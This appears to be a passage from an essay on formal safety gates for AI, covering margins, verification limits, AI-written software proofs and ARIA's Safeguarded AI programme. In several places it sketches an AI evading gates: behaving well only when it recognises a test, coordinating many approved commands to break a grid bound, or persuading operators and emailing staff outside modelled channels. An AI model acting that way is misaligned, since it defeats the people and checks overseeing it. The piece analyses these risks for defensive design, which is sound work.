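### What margins cost

A wider disturbance bound makes a guarantee harder to break but leaves the AI fewer permitted states. Suppose Kim's vehicle is approaching a wall, its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², and a slope or a push can cancel up to w of that. From speed v, it then needs up to v²/(2(4 − w)) metres to stop.

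| Disturbance allowed for, w (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 10 m/s (metres) | Highest safe speed 50 metres from the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 |
| 3.9 | 500 | 3.2 |
| More than 4 | Cannot stop | None |

The first unit of margin reduces the safe speed by 13%. Raising the margin from 3 to 3.9 removes two thirds of the remaining speed, and beyond 4 the safe set is empty, because the disturbance can push even a stationary vehicle into the wall. Margins therefore restrict the system little where the controls are much stronger than the disturbances, as for a jet over a desert, but they can't help where no control opposes the disturbance, as for an insulin-only pump during a long run.

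Better measurement can restore some of the freedom lost to cautious checks. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, a gate should refuse the move, even though the path is probably empty. A second camera could confirm more of the floor, and might cost less than running the robot more slowly all the time.

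Singletary and colleagues made their aircraft gate take over gradually, partly because cautious safety trips can stop a machine from doing its job. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim for industrial equipment, and uses a single setting to control how strongly the filter intervenes. Intervening later gives the AI more room but requires harder corrections, which Kim warns may exceed what the machine can do. The paper also offers a faster, learned version of the filter, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

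Schoellig and colleagues explain that strict limits can be impossible to satisfy or far too cautious under uncertainty, so designers often use soft constraints, which allow temporary violations at a penalty. In well-behaved (convex) problems with a large enough penalty, the system breaks a limit only when it can't keep it, which is a sensible way to handle an emergency. In other problems the controller may sacrifice safety for performance, and Kim argues that such a system is at best "safety-informed".

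People also loosen gates that get in their way, as one laboratory did with its safety sensors and Citigroup did with its price threshold. A somewhat narrower bound that operators leave in place may protect people better than a wide one they switch off, provided the narrower bound is still true.

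## Are guarantees for bounded domains the most that can be expected?

In all seven domains, the guarantees that hold up concern something that engineers have measured or that the gate itself counts. This suggests that the whole method is limited to such guarantees, though a gate can certify something in almost any domain. For example, it can ensure that an AI sends at most 100 emails a day, because it can count them, but it can't ensure that none of them deceives anyone.

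The claim is therefore that a gate can guarantee a result in the world for an unlimited number of actions only if somebody has modelled how actions lead to that result and tested how wrong the model can be. The method then can't cover a general-purpose agent that talks to people, uses the open internet or trades in markets, because nobody has such a model of what it affects. Few people dispute that these models are missing today, but there is disagreement about whether AI could supply them soon enough to matter.

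### The case for a ceiling

A proof applies to a description of the world, and someone has to show separately that the description is accurate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes this point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier only shift the safety problem, because people still need to be convinced that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

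Engineers who use proofs on real machines tend to prove only narrow claims. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check for design errors in the computer logic that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The proofs did not cover the landing itself.

Conversation is much harder to model than a landing. A chatbot's instructions for resetting an email password help both the account's owner and a thief who has taken the owner's phone. If the gate receives identical words in both cases, it has to allow both answers or refuse both. An invariant set does exist, because the gate can always stay within its limits by keeping the chatbot silent. But a gate that refused every answer someone could misuse would refuse most of the useful ones.

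Misinformation can also harm people the chatbot never talks to. A reader may post the answer online, put it in a speech or forward it to a stranger, so the model's designers can't list everyone whose beliefs it must include. Some of the harm comes from true statements that people repeat out of context.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that DNA synthesis machines should run only when given a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a weaker requirement, a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Hatfield-Dodds replied that requiring a proof of safety for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers don't know what much of the body's genetic material does.

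The gap is large, though the thousand years is a figure of speech. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to very few genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take days or years to cause harm.

Better simulations would still need measurements to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. At that resolution, a complete map of one person's brain at one moment would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

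Unlike a drain, people also react to the gate. A fraudster who learns which messages it blocks will write different ones. A bound estimated from people's past behavior may therefore stop being true once somebody relies on it.

### The case against a ceiling

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the one safeguard that doesn't weaken as AI improves, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys set rules, and similar checks at later stages. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design program, the data centre's chips, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof, so any of them could stop the attack.

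Checking whether a virus would make people ill is harder than checking whether a program can ever open a network connection. The program can be checked by analyzing its code, but checking the virus requires a model of the human body, and the proposal doesn't specify where that model would come from.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing becomes less informative as AI improves, because testers can try only a sample of situations and a more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well during it. A proof checker, however, works the same way whoever wrote the proof, and better AI can write bigger proofs and perhaps better models, so progress in AI could strengthen this safeguard. They are right about the checker, but the rest of the argument for proofs depends on whether AI gets better at modelling as quickly as it gets better at proving.

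Supporters reasonably answer the complaint that real systems are too messy to verify by pointing out that engineers can build less messy ones. A proof doesn't have to cover every possible reactor or road. Feeding a reactor slowly or fencing off a port, as in the earlier sections, replaces an unknown with a measurable limit. Which domains can be certified therefore depends partly on what people are willing to pay for. This approach doesn't help much with conversation, because engineers can't redesign the people an AI talks to.

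Some supporters also point out that physicists already know the basic laws of everyday matter and engineers have detailed models based on them. But the reaction between sodium and the solvent T2's chemists used follows from known physics in principle, yet it took a test in a heated cell to reveal it.

AI can now write proofs quickly, as hoped. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. Mathematicians had been collaborating on the same task since 2024.

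### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The best evidence about what fast proofs can do for safety comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test runs part of a library on an input and reports any crash. The team turned such tests into theorems stating that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker, a small trusted program, verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test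 Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks.

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that ordinary tests had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

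This kind of work used to take people years. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA says that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, not that its answers are right.

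The new guarantees have no time limit because every test starts a fresh copy of the program in the same state, so one proof covers every run. But the proofs assume that the program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and that the processor and operating system behave as described. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and hardware faults among the risks that the proofs don't cover.

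Code suits proof unusually well because Claude could reason about the exact bytes that a computer would run. The team still needed a model of the processor, but manufacturers design processors to follow a written specification, and chemicals have no such specification. ARIA notes that even a processor's specification is usually hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two manufacturers can read differently.

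One part of the project resembled validating a physical model. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team then compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on over 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences came from known edge cases. A chemical plant running one batch a day would need more than 4,600 years to make as many comparisons.

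In November, a team at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those lines are 0.4% of the total, but a mistake in them could invalidate the rest. The AI agents that searched for proofs worked autonomously, while people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

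Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make much the same point as Ammann, that when proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifications and models. Their company sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress this, but the Signal project supports their point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software a thousandfold, and he thinks readers can no longer assume, as they once could, that a careful team chose a property worth proving.

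Automating the proofs removes only part of the work of certifying a physical system. Suppose certifying a reactor takes 18 months of heat tests and flow records, then six months of mathematics. If AI did the mathematics instantly, certification would still take 18 months.

AI could also save some of those months by choosing better experiments, running them in robotic laboratories and comparing thousands of equipment records, which would have helped the American grid planners whose models didn't match their inverters. But if scale takes a year to build up on a cooling jacket, someone has to wait a year to see it or show that a faster test gives the same result. So far, AI has made guarantees much easier to obtain for software, somewhat easier for physical systems, and hardly any easier for conversation.

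### Joining proofs for parts into a proof for the whole

If AI makes small systems easy to certify, engineers might combine those guarantees into guarantees for large systems. Ammann makes this a central aim of the tooling that ARIA is funding. The plan is to build a common mathematical language in which people and AI agents can model very different systems, along with rules for combining the models and a library of results about when the combinations are valid.

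One method is assume-guarantee reasoning. The tank from the first section has a gate that keeps the level between 20 and 100 as long as 2 to 5 units drain away at each step. Suppose the drain feeds a factory, whose own gate keeps its draw between 2 and 5 units as long as the tank's level is between 20 and 100. Although each guarantee assumes the other, both hold for any number of steps if the level starts in range. The factory's first draw is then in range, so the tank's next level is too, and so is the draw after that, and so on by induction.

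Analysing systems separately takes much less computation than analysing them together. Two systems with three quantities each require a million grid points apiece, instead of the trillion required for all six quantities at once.

The argument can fail when parts share a resource. Suppose two of these tanks have separate gates but are filled from one main, which supplies 8 units a step. Each gate needs at most 5 units a step to keep its tank safe, so each proof looks fine. But if each tank loses 5 units at every step, together they lose 10 and gain only 8. Even if both start full, at least one will be below 20 by the 81st step.

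An AI that acts in several certified domains at once can break a guarantee even if the gate in each domain works correctly. A proof that covers every disturbance within a bound still holds if the AI causes the disturbance deliberately, but some bounds hold only because nobody has tried to exceed them. Suppose a grid's gate allows for a sudden shortfall of up to 1.8 gigawatts, and one AI runs 40 factories, each of which may switch on a 50-megawatt furnace at any time. If the AI starts all 40 furnaces together, demand jumps by 2 gigawatts, even though each factory's gate correctly approved its own command. Forty independent managers would almost never do this by chance, but an AI could do it in a second, perhaps only because the price of electricity had just dropped.

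The grid operator could require that no single controller change demand by more than a set amount within a few seconds. To enforce that, the operator would have to know which factories use the same AI, even if they bought it from different suppliers.

Links between domains through messages are harder to account for than links through electricity. If a factory's AI can email the grid operator's staff, it can affect the grid in a way that neither the factory's model nor the grid's includes. Seven certified domains make 21 pairs to check for such links, and access to the open internet connects all seven. Cutting the links is easier than modeling them, for example by running a separate copy of the AI in each domain, with no shared memory. But that gives up much of the benefit of one general-purpose agent.

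A combined proof also needs trust between the owners of the parts. Ammann observes that anyone who relies on another organisation's proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. A computer can check the proof itself, but finding out whether the other organisation's machine has the parts and settings that the proof describes takes an inspection, and the owner may change them afterwards.

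### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024, with £59 million in funding, to try to show that gatekeepers could work in practice. Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, said in its November 2024 announcement that if the programme could demonstrate a proof of concept, it would change how people think about AI safety. According to Ammann, the programme was then supposed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, by doing valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees.

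Much of this depended on one grant. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine-learning part, a general method for building AI agents that each manage one kind of system with quantitative guarantees.

ARIA later cancelled that grant and moved the £18 million to tooling. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that better tools for them seemed a wiser investment than specialised systems.

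Next, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, though it let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. The physical applications were meant to demonstrate a way to deploy AI that was much less risky than a general chat interface. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A safer way to deploy AI reduces risk much less if anyone can get the same abilities from openly available AI.

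The May 2026 thesis, in which Ammann judged timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely, came with a £20 million funding call for verified security software. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build the software and one independent team to attack it, in eight-week cycles that each include a week of attacks. The plan includes attackers because a specification may leave out real ways of breaking in.

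ARIA's stated reasons are the pace of AI progress, the open availability of risky models, the urgency of cyberattacks and the poor prospects for international agreement. A sceptic could infer from all this that ARIA also found the physical world too hard to model, but ARIA has not given that as a reason. The tools it is funding should eventually describe physical systems too, and Ammann lists medical devices, industrial processes and aircraft among possible later uses.

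Still, ARIA's case for software depends on an advantage that physical systems lack. A purely digital attack consists of bits sent through wires, so in principle defenders can describe everything an attacker could do and prove that none of it works. Nobody can describe every contaminant that might get into a reactor. Cybersecurity is both more urgent and easier to specify, so the choice fits both ARIA's explanation and the sceptic's. A return to physical applications before the programme ends in late 2027 would be more telling. Ammann leaves open another funding call that year.

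For epidemiology, ecology and the economy, where models are poor, the thesis has the more modest goal of models that experts can audit, and explicitly not certified autonomy. This comes close to accepting a limit in those fields, at least for this programme.

Even in cybersecurity, human involvement limits what a guarantee can cover. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that trick people or compromise suppliers, which proofs about the targeted software would not stop.

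### Guarding a few dangerous facilities

Even if nobody can certify a general-purpose AI, people can install gates that check commands to the most dangerous equipment it might reach. The AI could say anything to anyone, but it could start a reactor or order a strand of DNA only through a gate. The gate's designers would need to model the reactor but not the AI's conversations. The gate would also have to check human commands, because the AI might persuade an operator to give a command on its behalf.

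How much this helps depends on whether the danger is an accident or an attack. Suppose 100 laboratories own DNA synthesis machines and 99 of them install gates that work. If mistakes are equally likely at every laboratory, the gates remove 99% of the risk that an AI will make a careless one. They may remove very little of the risk from someone determined to make a virus, because the attacker can look for the laboratory without a working gate. A country that refused to require gates would give attackers a similar opening, so the poor prospects for international agreement matter more for attacks than for accidents.

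Several gates in a row can help only if they fail for different reasons. If they all compare orders with the same list of known pathogens, a new virus that isn't on the list will pass them all.

Another proposal is to avoid general-purpose agents and use AI only to write verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this could last. He argues that machine learning will outperform explicit software at some jobs, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then taking that action. If he is right, uncertified agents will exist anyway, which makes it more valuable to guard the equipment they can reach.

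Software proofs that are easier to produce help with this, because every gate contains software that an AI might attack. In a DARPA project, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. If AI can now produce such proofs in weeks, they would be practical for gates in all seven domains.

Verified software could also limit a general-purpose agent in ways that don't require a model of people, such as capping its spending or restricting it to a list of permitted websites. But a spending cap does little to stop persuasive messages, which cost almost nothing to send.
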